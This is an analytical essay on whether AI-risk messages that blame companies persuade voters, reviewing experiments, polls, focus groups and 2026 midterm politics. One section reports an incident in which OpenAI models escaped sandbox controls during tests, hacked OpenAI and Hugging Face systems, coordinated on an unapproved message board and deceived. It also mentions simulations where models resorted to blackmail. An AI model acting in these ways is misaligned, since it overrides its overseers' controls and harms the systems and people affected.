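The pessimistic speech changed opinions but not willingness to act, so a critic could fairly say that it didn't mobilise anybody. But the petitions gave an angry reader little to sign. The one closest to the company-blaming argument complains about tech tycoons but asks policymakers to protect workers, and none of the three called for a company to be inspected, fined or sued. Battiston and colleagues also couldn't match signatures on Change.org to the speech each signer had read, so the 3 percent figure doesn't show which speech led people to sign.

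The speeches mostly influenced people who had believed the opposite. The balanced and pessimistic speeches raised concern about job losses mainly among people who had started out optimistic, and the optimistic speech lowered demand for intervention only among pessimists. By contrast, Haider-Markel and Joslyn had concluded that messages about blame for gun violence change hardly anyone's mind. In late 2024, AI was a newer subject than gun violence, with weaker party loyalties, and 29 percent of respondents gave no clear opinion on how it would affect jobs. That left more room to persuade people, though there may be less now.

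The effect also faded. When Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the same people about two months later, they found no remaining difference between the groups on whether politicians should intervene or on any particular policy. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had fallen, which could have outweighed the influence of a single speech. Most published message tests measure opinion within minutes of a single exposure, although few campaigns rely on showing people a message only once.

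It is unclear whether blaming a visible human culprit would have worked better. Battiston and colleagues cite work by Sophie Borwein and others, who found that political messages about protecting workers are less effective when the threat is automation and AI than when it is offshoring or immigration. Offshoring has an obvious decision-maker and immigration has people voters can resent, whereas automation seems to happen by itself. If that explains the difference, blaming an AI company might help by giving voters someone to hold responsible for job losses. But the difference could equally arise because voters understand offshoring better or have heard politicians talk about it for longer.

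### Who does the acting

A writer can say that an AI system decides what people see, or that a company uses the system to decide it. Critics worry that the first wording hides the company's role. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether the wording changes whom people hold responsible when something goes wrong.

Between January and May 2026, researchers recruited 900 Americans without a background in computer science through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They kept the 815 who answered at least seven of nine reading questions correctly. Each person read a packet of articles, seven or eight pages long, about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which choose what people see on sites such as YouTube and Amazon). Half the packets on each subject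 used anthropomorphic language, which describes AI as having human abilities or as the one acting. The rest described the same AI as a tool or used more mechanical verbs.

The packets on recommendation systems are the most relevant to blame. In the anthropomorphic version, the systems themselves were "strongly influencing" what people buy, while in the other, "companies use them to strongly influence" it. The two versions present the same facts but name different actors, which is close to a test of company blame, although neither accuses the company of doing anything wrong.

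Before and after reading, people ranked three parties from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3) for harms in short scenarios: the user, the AI's developer or deployer, and the AI system itself. Before reading, the group assigned the anthropomorphic articles on language models held users most responsible, with an average rank of 1.77, followed by developers and deployers at about 2.06 and the AI system at 2.17. The figure for developers and deployers follows from the other two, because the three ranks always add up to six.

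The wording made almost no difference. In the groups that read about recommendation systems, the AI system's average rank changed by 0.01 after the anthropomorphic version and by −0.03 after the version in which companies did the influencing. Hou and colleagues assessed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 3 in favour of no effect means the data were three times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did. When they combined the two subjects, the Bayes factors favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including the responsibility of users, developers or deployers, and the AI itself. The result for the remaining outcome, whether AI would match human teachers, was inconclusive.

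The experiment supports only the narrow conclusion that making a company the subject of a sentence, without accusing it of anything, does not shift blame. Hou and colleagues deliberately chose neutral articles, so they did not test accusations such as a campaigner's claim that companies are cutting corners.

Their responsibility question is also a poor measure of company blame. It groups developers with deployers, so when a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer wrong information about allergies, one answer covers both the restaurant and the company that built the AI. Several scenarios draw blame toward the user, such as a student who copies a wrong answer or someone who deliberately runs a misinformation campaign. A ranking also can't show when someone who already ranks the developer first comes to blame it more.

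A fifth group of 97 people read a packet that Hou and colleagues called "Doomsday". It contained excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* article about the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google to warn about AI, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Most of the packet seems to have made arguments about the technology itself, since the reading test covered systems whose goals drift and ways an AI might seek power.

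These readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively afterwards, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also lost confidence that testing can make AI safe, with a factor of about 37. For their views on the responsibility of developers and deployers, the data were about three times as likely under no change as under a change. The frightening account of the technology therefore raised concern without shifting blame, as one would expect if people don't blame the companies until someone points to them.

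That reading needs caution because the doomsday packet had no comparison group, so Hou and colleagues could only compare people's answers before and after reading it, and because the scenarios about responsibility differed between the two surveys. Still, the loss of confidence in testing should worry advocates, many of whom use warnings like these to argue for mandatory safety tests. People who finish the warning believing that tests don't work may see little point in requiring them.

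A much rougher test compared arguments for AI risk directly. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the small research group AI Impacts, describes four informal polls of about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main one. The group asked people how likely advanced AI was to cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power, showed them one of eleven arguments, and asked again.

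In the main poll, 20 percent of respondents raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 points. The arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, such as people with bad aims, catastrophic tools and the speed of change. Arguments about dangerous new agents, such as AI as a second intelligent species, came next. This is slight evidence that warnings about what people do with AI raise estimates more than warnings about what AI does, but the arguments about people were not specifically about companies.

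With eleven arguments and 500 people, each argument had about 45 readers, far too few to rank the arguments reliably. One was a dummy that claimed only that AI would contribute a lot to music production. It was among the worst at raising estimates but came third for how compelling people found it. People can therefore rate an argument as compelling even when it gives no reason to worry, and many of the message tests described earlier relied on this kind of rating.

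Some professional advice on framing appears to discourage company blame. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, a non-profit that studies how to communicate about social issues, recommends moving away from stories centred on corporate interests and inevitable harms. The institute's toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), does tell communicators to show the people involved at every stage, from choosing an AI's purpose to using its results, because this "restores agency and responsibility to humans". But it warns against dwelling on the prejudice of individual programmers.

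FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes experiments in three online surveys of 7,867 American adults, run between July 2022 and March 2023. People read one short message for at least 30 seconds, or no message at all, and then answered questions about AI and policy. Every message was about AI and bias, for instance in policing or health care, so the experiments give no direct evidence on warnings about weapons, lost jobs or loss of control. They were also mostly run before the public became familiar with ChatGPT, which was released in November 2022. Advice that suits a discussion of biased data might fail in a campaign against reckless companies, and no one has tested whether it does.

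### Videos that help Democrats

Blue Rose Research has published the most direct experimental claim in favour of blaming companies. It pooled survey experiments that it ran between January 2025 and March 2026 on more than 1,000 social-media and influencer-style videos, and sorted the videos by topic. It reports that "AI-specific populism" raised support for Democrats more than other topics did.

The experiment measures support for Democrats, which can change independently of concern about AI. If one of these videos alarms a Republican about AI companies but he still dislikes the Democrats as much as before, the result is recorded as no effect. If a Democrat who already dislikes the companies feels warmer towards her party for taking them on, the result is recorded as a success, though her opinion of AI hasn't changed. This is the right measure for a firm that advises Democrats. It may mislead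 somebody who wants votes from both parties for an AI bill, since a video could raise support for Democrats by making AI look like a Democratic cause.

The published example also contains much more than blame. The narrator attacks mega-corporations and predicts that AI will eliminate 75 percent of jobs within five years. He then offers a plan that he says corporations and billionaires will pay for, with a guaranteed new job, protected income up to $250,000, free health care and secure housing. He ends by accusing the other side of working "for the bots". Viewers may have responded to the villain, the scale of the threat or the offer of free health care. The villains are also mostly employers who replace their staff, including many companies that have never built an AI model.

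Blue Rose has published little about its method. The slides don't explain how many people watched each video, what the comparison group saw or how staff decided that a video counted as AI populism. With so many videos, some will appear unusually effective by luck alone. If 1,000 videos had the same true effect, and each estimate had a standard error of one point, about 23 would still score two or more points above the average. Averaging across a topic's videos reduces this problem only if the topic has many videos.

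The result is still decent evidence that Democrats can attack corporations over AI without losing support. Each experiment assigned people at random, so a video's effect is unlikely to come from who happened to watch it, and a firm that sells advice to campaigns has good reason to want to know what works. But the result is weak evidence that the attack, rather than the promises that came with it, persuaded people.

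### Candidates who side against the companies

The Institute for Family Studies looked at votes from the other direction. As well as testing quotations, Toscano and Stone ran an experiment in the same survey on how a candidate's position on AI affects voters. They asked people whether they would be more or less likely to vote for a candidate in their district in 2026, and randomly varied the candidate's party and position. The candidate was a Democrat or a Republican who supported one of three things:

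- laws making AI companies liable for harms to children
- preemption of state AI rules
- faster permits for power generation for AI data centres

Each person saw one of the six combinations. Toscano and Stone scored each combination as the share of people who became more likely to vote for the candidate minus the share who became less likely.

Supporting AI companies' liability for harms to children helped candidates of both parties. Trump voters strongly favoured Republican candidates who supported it, and Harris voters strongly favoured Democratic ones. This position is the closest to the company-blaming argument because it makes the firm pay. But child safety is popular whoever is at fault, and the experiment had no candidate who wanted to protect children from AI in some other way, such as by teaching them about it in school, so it can't separate support for liability from support for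 child safety.

Nationally, Republican-leaning voters were roughly neutral towards candidates who supported preemption, but their views varied by state. Toscano and Stone sorted the states into the 17 where Trump did best in 2024, the 17 in the middle, and the 16 where he did worst plus Washington, DC. In the states where Trump did best, voters from both camps were strongly negative about Republican candidates who backed preemption. In the states where he did worst, Republican-leaning voters favoured such candidates. Supporting faster permits for data-centre power hurt candidates among Democrats and made little difference among Republicans, with perhaps a slight penalty in the states where Trump did best.

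Toscano and Stone conclude that Trump voters in red states strongly support candidates who oppose AI companies. The liability result supports this conclusion, but the preemption result is harder to interpret. A Republican in Louisiana could punish a candidate for backing preemption because he dislikes the federal government overruling his state legislature on any subject, even if he has nothing in particular against OpenAI.

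The regional pattern also rests on small groups. Dividing about 6,200 people by six combinations, three kinds of state and two political camps leaves about 170 per group on average, so each group's net score has a margin of error of around ten points either way. Toscano and Stone grouped the states after noticing that Republicans in their six focus states differed from Republicans elsewhere. They had expected red-state Trump voters to behave differently, so the grouping wasn't arbitrary, but finding the same pattern in a new sample would be more convincing. Their institute opposes preemption, which is another reason to want a new test.

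They warn that people's own reports of how their vote would shift deserve considerable scepticism. When asked whether a position makes them more likely to vote for a candidate, people may just say whether they like the position. Someone can truthfully answer "more likely" and still never vote for a Democrat. A stricter experiment would describe two complete candidates with positions on prices, immigration and AI, randomly vary the AI position, and ask only whom people would choose. AI ranks low among voters' issues in Blue Rose's tracking, which suggests that the effect would be smaller in such an experiment.

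### How to isolate the culprit

None of these researchers set out to test blame, and in every experiment something else changed along with it. Battiston and colleagues changed the forecast and the promised policy, Blue Rose's videos combined a villain with a generous programme, and Toscano and Stone varied the remedy without giving any argument for it. To isolate the effect of blame, an experiment has to keep these other elements constant.

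An experiment could use a three-sentence message and change only the middle sentence. Every reader would see the same opening, such as "AI systems could soon copy themselves onto other computers and resist being switched off", and the same request at the end, such as "Congress should require independent safety tests before any release." The middle sentences below are examples, each 14 words long.

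| Version | Middle sentence |
|---|---|
| Technology | The systems are so complex that nobody can reliably predict what they will do. |
| Companies, no motive | The companies building the systems have not found a reliable way to control them. |
| Companies, profit | The companies building the systems skip safety work because it would reduce their profits. |
| Companies, racing | The companies building the systems skip safety work because each fears losing to rivals. |

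Comparing the technology version with the no-motive version shows the effect of naming the companies. Adding the profit motive shows the effect of accusing them of greed, and comparing the profit and racing versions shows whether people accept competition as an excuse.

The messages should also come from the same speaker or be unsigned. If a priest blamed companies and an engineer described the technology, researchers couldn't tell whether the speaker or the message caused any difference in responses. The experiment also needs a group that reads nothing, because a company message could do better than a technology message even if both backfired.

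Researchers could also randomly vary the last sentence of the message, so that some people read a call for Congress to act, others a call for independent inspectors, and others a call for courts to make companies pay. If distrust of government weakens the company-blaming argument, blaming companies should raise support for inspectors or lawsuits more than support for action by Congress. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which researchers compare government proposals with proposals from private firms. That design varies who writes the rules, but the same technique would work for varying who gets the blame.

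Researchers should ask about policy before asking whom people blame, since the blame question alone could remind the technology group about the companies. They still need the blame question to check that the company messages increased blame. If they didn't, a null result on regulation would only show that the wording was weak. Researchers should also ask how concerned people are about AI, because a message might make people angrier at companies but no more worried about AI. To measure action, they would need a separate petition link for each version so that they could count signatures by version.

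The samples would have to be large. To have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed for each version is roughly

n = 16 × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the share who support a policy and d is the difference between two versions, both written as decimals. If about half of people support the policy, detecting a gap of 5 points takes 1,600 people per version, and detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 4,400. Battiston and colleagues found effects of roughly 3 to 7 points on wanting intervention when they compared their speeches with no speech at all. Two warnings that differ in one sentence would probably differ by less.

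To detect that blaming companies works 3 points better among Democrats than among Republicans, researchers would need nearly 18,000 people per version, assuming an even split between the parties. That is about four times as many as they would need to detect a 3-point effect overall. A study of a couple of thousand people that finds "no difference between the parties" will usually have been too small to detect one.

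A last refinement would be to include a company's reply in the experiment. In AI Impacts' first poll, people saw counterarguments listed beneath each argument for AI risk, and 21 of them lowered their estimate of the danger while 7 raised it. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, more people raised their estimate than lowered it. These numbers are tiny, but in a real campaign a company replies when it is accused, while a warning about the technology may not draw a reply from anyone in particular. Researchers could therefore show half the participants a rebuttal after the message, such as "our engineers test every system for months", and see which version keeps more of its effect.

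## Focus groups, and the problem of quoting company heads

Campaigners often support warnings about AI by quoting the people who build it, because a listener who doubts an activist may believe Elon Musk or the head of OpenAI. But if they also say that nobody should trust AI companies, they give that listener a reason to doubt Musk as well. In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious tested arguments based on such warnings in focus groups of conservatives and liberals, and dropped the arguments after the first round.

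### Two rounds of dial tests

Engagious runs monthly online focus groups with NPR and the research company Sago. Engagious' *Swing Voter Project* describes the participants as people who voted for Joe Biden in 2020 and Donald Trump in 2024. For its AI project, Engagious held dial tests on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20, 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

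The published results, Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), fill only a few pages and don't name a sponsor or report group sizes or dial scores. Without the scores, readers have to rely on the firm's account of which passages did well. Engagious calls its main finding "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails", so any client probably wanted such a narrative.

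The firm planned to start with worries people already had, such as jobs and harm to children, then use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and finish with a call for regulation. In the first-round script, the reason to worry about catastrophe was that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

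It may not have mattered much for policy. Participants in that round supported all six of the proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe:

- testing of AI systems by the Department of Energy
- compulsory reporting of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- stronger export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing
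- more say for citizens over data centres

Engagious doesn't explain why conservatives were harder to convince. General distrust of AI companies doesn't easily explain it, because in Quinnipiac's 2026 survey Democrats were more likely than Republicans to feel unrepresented by the people who run AI, yet here the liberals were the ones who believed them. Perhaps the liberals already thought AI was dangerous. The conservatives may have taken the warnings for scaremongering. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had encouraged that view in March 2026, when he complained that AI chief executives were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public", according to Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026).

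### Distrusting a man and believing his warning

Critics of the companies sometimes use both arguments at once. A column on the conservative site TheBlaze says that left and right now both distrust many of the institutions developing AI. It then cites Musk's and Amodei's estimates of the danger, 20 and 25 percent, as evidence from the people closest to the technology.

The columnist could reply that a warning is more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest. We believe a car maker who admits that his brakes fail, even if we doubt his praise of them. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* makes the related point that Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voluntarily signed the 2023 Center for AI Safety statement on extinction, although it ranked their own product with pandemics and nuclear war.

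The reply works only if the listener thinks the warning costs the speaker something. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the point precisely:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance he would warn if the danger were real ÷ chance he would warn if it were not)

In an invented example, two people each think there is a 10 percent chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 9. The first thinks an executive would warn the public 60 percent of the time if the danger were real and 10 percent if it were not. A warning multiplies her odds by six, which raises her estimate to 40 percent. The second thinks frightening talk sells AI, so he expects a warning 60 percent of the time if the danger is real and 50 percent if it isn't. A warning raises his estimate only to about 12 percent. People who agreed about AI beforehand can therefore react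 very differently to the same quotation.

Many people have given the public reasons to think like the second listener, including one of the executives in Engagious' script. In April 2026, Amodei repeated his fears about unemployment just after Anthropic had unveiled a model it considered too powerful for general release. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reports that Altman called this "fear-based marketing", so a campaign that quotes both men is quoting one who has publicly dismissed the other's warnings.

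Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a group that scrutinises automated decision-making, takes the suspicion further in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. He argues that tobacco companies responded to damaging evidence by sowing doubt and asking for more research, whereas AI companies respond to bad evidence and the threat of regulation by talking up future risks. In September, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger posted that the odds of human extinction within a decade were over 10 percent. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took his post for either a blunder or deliberate fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public.

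The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. He argues that if companies were using extinction as a sales pitch, they would not discourage their staff from discussing it, and worried employees would not keep resigning in order to speak. This is a good defence of the employees but a weaker one of their bosses, because a company could easily want its chief executive to talk about danger in carefully chosen words and its engineers to keep quiet. A better defence of the bosses is that others with just as much AI to sell, such as Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, have played down the danger.

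Quoting company heads' warnings clashes with some attacks on the companies more than others. A campaign that accuses company heads of misleading the public can't easily ask people to believe them about extinction. Accusing them of greed does less damage, since it undermines the warning only for listeners who think the companies profit from fear. Accusing them of racing fits the warnings well, because it describes a chief executive who fears his own product but builds it anyway in case a rival does. Engagious doesn't report testing the quotations with different accusations.

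Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) offers some evidence on how people treat a speaker they distrust. Between March 23 and April 3, 2026, the firm recorded 1,087 American adults answering open questions aloud, then transcribed and sorted the answers. One question quoted Musk's claim that AI is a far greater danger than nuclear warheads and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. The firm reports that the warning resonated with many people but that a majority did not trust him to manage it. Several pointed out, without prompting, that he was building the thing he warned about, while a significant minority thought his intelligence and record made him better placed than most to handle the risk.

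People can apparently take a warning seriously and still not want the speaker in charge. A campaign quoting Musk in favour of regulation would need people to respond that way. But the question was only about managing the risk, so the claim that the warning "landed" is the firm's interpretation of the recordings. Conservatives in the Engagious groups could have been among the people who didn't believe the warning.

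The same study has better evidence that people give a company credit for acting against its interest. Slingshot Strategies told people that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had then blacklisted it and signed a deal with OpenAI. People praised Anthropic across party lines, and some took the blacklisting as proof that it had been right. A 27-year-old Democrat from Ohio said the company "should get a medal". Anthropic had given up a customer, a much larger sacrifice than giving a warning in an interview.

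### An incident instead of the executives

Between the two rounds, the full extent of a real incident at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, became public, and Engagious used it in place of Musk, Altman and Amodei. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and of Hugging Face's. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an investigation for the research groups METR and Redwood Research, describes a hack lasting several days, which the AI agents coordinated on an unapproved message board.

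Engagious reports that the new passage had a "sizable persuasive effect". In the first round, participants had dismissed the future risks as conjecture, and the new passage gave them an example. Most had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Mission: Impossible* and specific episodes of *Star Trek*.

Trippenbach and colleagues, whose ranking test put extinction messages last, had offered a reason to expect this. They cite the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. They note that American searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of expert warnings and rose only when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots in August 2025. They also worried that Hollywood makes AI takeover look like a superhero story. The second Engagious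 script admitted that the risk sounded like science fiction, which may have answered that objection, but only because the script could then describe something that had happened.

Fortune (2026) suggested the same explanation for why Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, drew far more attention in September than people who had warned about AI earlier. It described the Hugging Face incident as a tangible example, but also mentioned anxiety about jobs and data centres and Coxon's confident manner. The conservative site The Daily Wire (2026) was unimpressed by Coxon, calling him "this random guy", but described the incident as real. That is only one column, but it matches the response of conservatives in Engagious' groups, who rejected the messengers but accepted that the event was real.

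### Whose story was it?

The incident supports both the technology argument and the company-blaming argument. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and stressed that its agents had taken dangerous actions without a human directing them. But OpenAI had chosen to run the tests with reduced safeguards, and in late May one of its teams had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the signs that the company missed or failed to act on. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article reports the company's conclusion that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) as of security.

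Engagious seems to have presented the OpenAI incident mostly as a technology story. In its outline, an OpenAI model escapes its "sandbox" (the sealed-off computer where it was supposed to stay), hacks others and engages in deception, while the company appears only as the model's owner. The script can't have drawn on OpenAI's full report, which described what its staff had overlooked, because OpenAI published it on August 26, six days after the last group met. The script does blame the companies later, when it introduces the six policies and says government has to act because the frontier companies are not taking safety seriously.

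The second script changed several things at once, which makes it hard to say what persuaded people. In the part about future risks, it removed three executives, added an incident and acknowledged the science fiction. Conservatives may have responded to the incident, or to the removal of speakers they didn't believe. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. The new claim did much better, particularly with liberals, and could have made listeners more receptive to what followed.

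A randomised experiment could separate the effects of the first two changes by testing four scripts: one that quoted the executives, one that described the incident, one that did both and one that did neither.

Focus groups are far too small to measure how common a reaction is or whether it changed between rounds. Suppose each group had ten people, making 20 conservatives per round, and the script convinced eight of them in July and 13 in August. That would be a rise from 40 to 65 percent, but chance alone could produce a gap that big fairly often. Participants also weren't picked at random from the population, and one forceful person can sway several others. Engagious' finding about conservatives and the executives is a good hypothesis and a reason to test quotations before paying to broadcast them, but it doesn't show how many conservatives dismiss warnings from company heads.

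Focus groups are better than surveys at showing why a message fails. Engagious learned that "AI is making people dumber" did badly because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber, although they worried about its effect on children. The groups also heard an opposing script that made promises about health, food and the economy. People didn't believe many of these promises, and they didn't accept AI as an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. Engagious says the script contained many weak arguments, so a real industry campaign would probably do better.

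### Blame in people's own words

People who talk freely about AI often blame its makers, usually in general terms. Slingshot Strategies named six AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and asked whether people had strong feelings about any of them. Most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. Those with opinions talked about ethics, privacy and whether companies put profit before the public. Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL* (2026), which announced the study, quotes a 75-year-old Democrat from New Jersey who predicts that companies would take shortcuts on safety because profit is their bottom line. It also quotes a 41-year-old Republican from Colorado who doubts that any company stops to ask "whether they should" do what AI lets them do. The firm chose the quotations, and three of the four about companies come from Democrats, so we can't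 tell from them which party complains more.

People directed their anger at a company head when the question described a specific harm. Slingshot Strategies told people that Musk's chatbot, Grok, had created and shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women, many without their consent, and more than 23,000 of children. Outrage was the most common response, at 34 percent, and was shared across the usual political divides. Many people blamed Musk, even though the question described the chatbot as acting. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, describing the AI or the company as acting made no difference to blame. The results may differ because Slingshot's question described an appalling act and named the owner.

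Trippenbach and colleagues offer a wider explanation for this kind of resentment. In surveys, people who are badly off tend to distrust institutions and worry more about AI. The researchers infer from this pattern that such people may see AI as one part of a system that already works against them. If that is right, blaming AI companies would appeal most to people with a general sense of grievance, and many of them would also distrust the government that has to restrain the companies.

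### Who regulates the regulators

Conservatives in the Engagious groups were reluctantly willing to accept government regulation after hearing about present and future dangers. In both rounds they were more receptive to particular measures than to the idea of "more regulation", because they mistrusted bureaucracy. The particular measures probably appealed to them more because each specified what a company must do, such as report an incident, without suggesting a large new agency. Two of the six measures also gave power to states and local citizens instead of Washington.

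Some conservative men also objected that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself. Most favoured a binding international agreement, so for them the worry about China was an argument for wider rules.

Liberals in the second round also liked the specific measures, but some expected companies to flout them or government to enforce them incompetently. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. For a campaign that blames companies, her doubt is a harder problem than the conservatives' dislike of bureaucracy, which the campaign can address with narrower proposals. She accepts the proposals but doubts that anyone will carry them out, and the worse the campaign makes the companies look, the more likely she is to think they will get around the rules.

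Guardrails Alliance, a Democrat-allied super PAC, heard similar doubts in focus groups in Michigan, Ohio and Iowa in August and September 2026. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Shaunna Thomas of the Alliance described the groups to the journalist Jael Holzman in an interview published as *How to Channel Voters’ Anxieties About Data Centers*. According to Thomas, participants had little confidence in either government regulators or AI companies, and saw AI as a way for a handful of people to gain wealth and power. They trusted state regulators more than federal ones and deeply opposed preemption, because they saw more evidence of democracy working in the states.

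Thomas wants Democrats to campaign against "AI oligarchs", and she gave no group sizes, so her account needs at least as much caution as Engagious'. Participants in the Guardrails Alliance groups had mixed views of specific policies, whereas those in the Engagious groups liked all six policies on their list. The difference in policies may explain this, because Thomas was also talking about how to share the wealth that AI creates, which is more divisive than testing or a kill switch.

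Money was a sensitive subject in her groups for another reason. Some participants brought up Trump's proposal for cash payments to communities that accept data centres, which they saw as a short-term inducement to put up with a technology they didn't trust. Thomas said people did not want to be "bribed" and wanted limits on the companies' power first. She also thought that an endorsement from the president or a big AI company would change how people saw such an idea. A company accused of greed may therefore reinforce that suspicion by offering to share its profits.

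## Left and right populism and the 2026 elections

In 2026, politicians in both American parties accused AI companies of putting their own interests ahead of everyone else's. They disagreed mainly over who should restrain the companies. Voters could respond in the November midterm elections for Congress and many state offices, but the candidates making the accusation were also arguing about prices, Donald Trump and a war with Iran.

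### Who should restrain the companies

Left-wing populists usually blame billionaires. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said after his party's victory that the new House majority must "protect Americans' jobs, freedom, and lives from AI billionaires", according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Casar's wing of the party treats AI as part of its older opposition to concentrated wealth. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas against a candidate Elon Musk had spent $205 million to help, said, without singling out AI, that the result sent a message to "every billionaire mega-donor".

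The left mostly proposes federal remedies. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, tied AI to jobs and affordability. *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reports that he wants a cabinet-level agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Senator Ed Markey promised to send AI companies many subpoenas. On October 29, House progressives introduced a resolution against bailing out AI companies if the investment boom collapses, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). The bailout experiment by Colonnelli and colleagues suggests that this should be one of the easier positions to win public support for.

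Jon Ossoff, a Democratic senator who won re-election in Georgia, used AI executives' warnings without asking anyone to trust the executives. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* quotes his victory speech: "Tech titans build bunkers while warning the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction." The line turns the warnings against the executives, who apparently believe them and are protecting only themselves. Listeners who think talk of extinction is marketing might still dismiss the line, but distrust of the companies alone is no reason to. It would be a good line to test on the conservatives who rejected the executives' warnings in Engagious' focus groups.

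Republicans who blame the companies talk more about workers, children and the authority of the states. Toscano and Stone tested one example, Hawley's line about the working man. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia sponsored an AI transparency bill that the White House pressed him to drop. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he kept going, criticised money from AI super PACs and tech oligarchs, and won his June contest for a state Senate seat. Byron Donalds, whom Florida elected governor in November, also publicly backed state AI rules.

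The elite that Fiefia opposed was partly in Washington, as right-wing populists would expect, but it included a White House held by his own party. Trump told Americans that they should go without a data centre if they wanted to live in "squalor". *The tech industry has officially become Republican-coded* (California Political Review, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which voters across the political spectrum assumed that most top tech chief executives were conservative, and a plurality believed that tech was the Republican Party's biggest financial backer. A Republican who calls tech bosses a hostile elite is therefore attacking people whom many voters see as his party's donors, while a Democrat can attack those donors and the Republican Party together.

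The parties' themes overlap a good deal. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who won a Senate seat in South Carolina, campaigned for phone-free schools and more protection for children online. Celeste Maloy, a Republican representative from Utah, has proposed federal evaluations of whether AI systems create nuclear risks. Liability and state laws could attract both sides. A new federal agency, or guaranteed jobs for people who lose work to AI, would have more trouble winning support on the right.

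### Making the companies' money the issue

In April 2026, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, advised his party to attack the AI industry's election spending. "People do not want AI companies to run them over culturally and economically," he told Politico, as quoted in Newsmax's *Poll* (2026). The word "culturally" is unusual in Democratic versions of this message, and a conservative could have used it.

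Politico had just commissioned a poll on the subject from Public First, a polling company separate from the AI super PAC network of the same name. It surveyed 2,035 American adults online between April 11 and 14. Newsmax reported that 44 percent said AI was developing too quickly, and that two-thirds backed lawmakers who would either impose strict rules on AI or set broad principles for overseeing it. Because the two-thirds figure combines two quite different policies, it doesn't show how many people wanted strict rules.

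The poll also found that only 9 percent of people had heard of Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network working for lighter AI rules, compared with 48 percent for the National Rifle Association. This was a practical obstacle to Murphy's plan, because anyone attacking a candidate for taking Leading the Future's money would first have had to explain what it was.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, and Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns for strong AI regulation, later surveyed more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio. According to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*, when asked about super PACs backed by AI companies or their executives, roughly three-quarters, including about three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from them. About 85 percent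 were concerned about AI companies and tech executives spending money to influence the midterms, and about 72 percent were concerned about money from the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobbying group.

These figures probably overstate the effect on votes, as Toscano and Stone warned about their own similar questions. Few people would tell a pollster that corporate money makes a candidate more attractive. The comparison with the Israel lobby is more useful, since both items invited the same kind of disapproval. About 60 percent of voters in each state also agreed that AI could eventually threaten humanity's survival, so many who disliked the companies' money also accepted the argument about the technology. The poll did not test the two arguments against each other.

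The wording also covers groups that want *more* regulation, since some of those take money from an AI company too.

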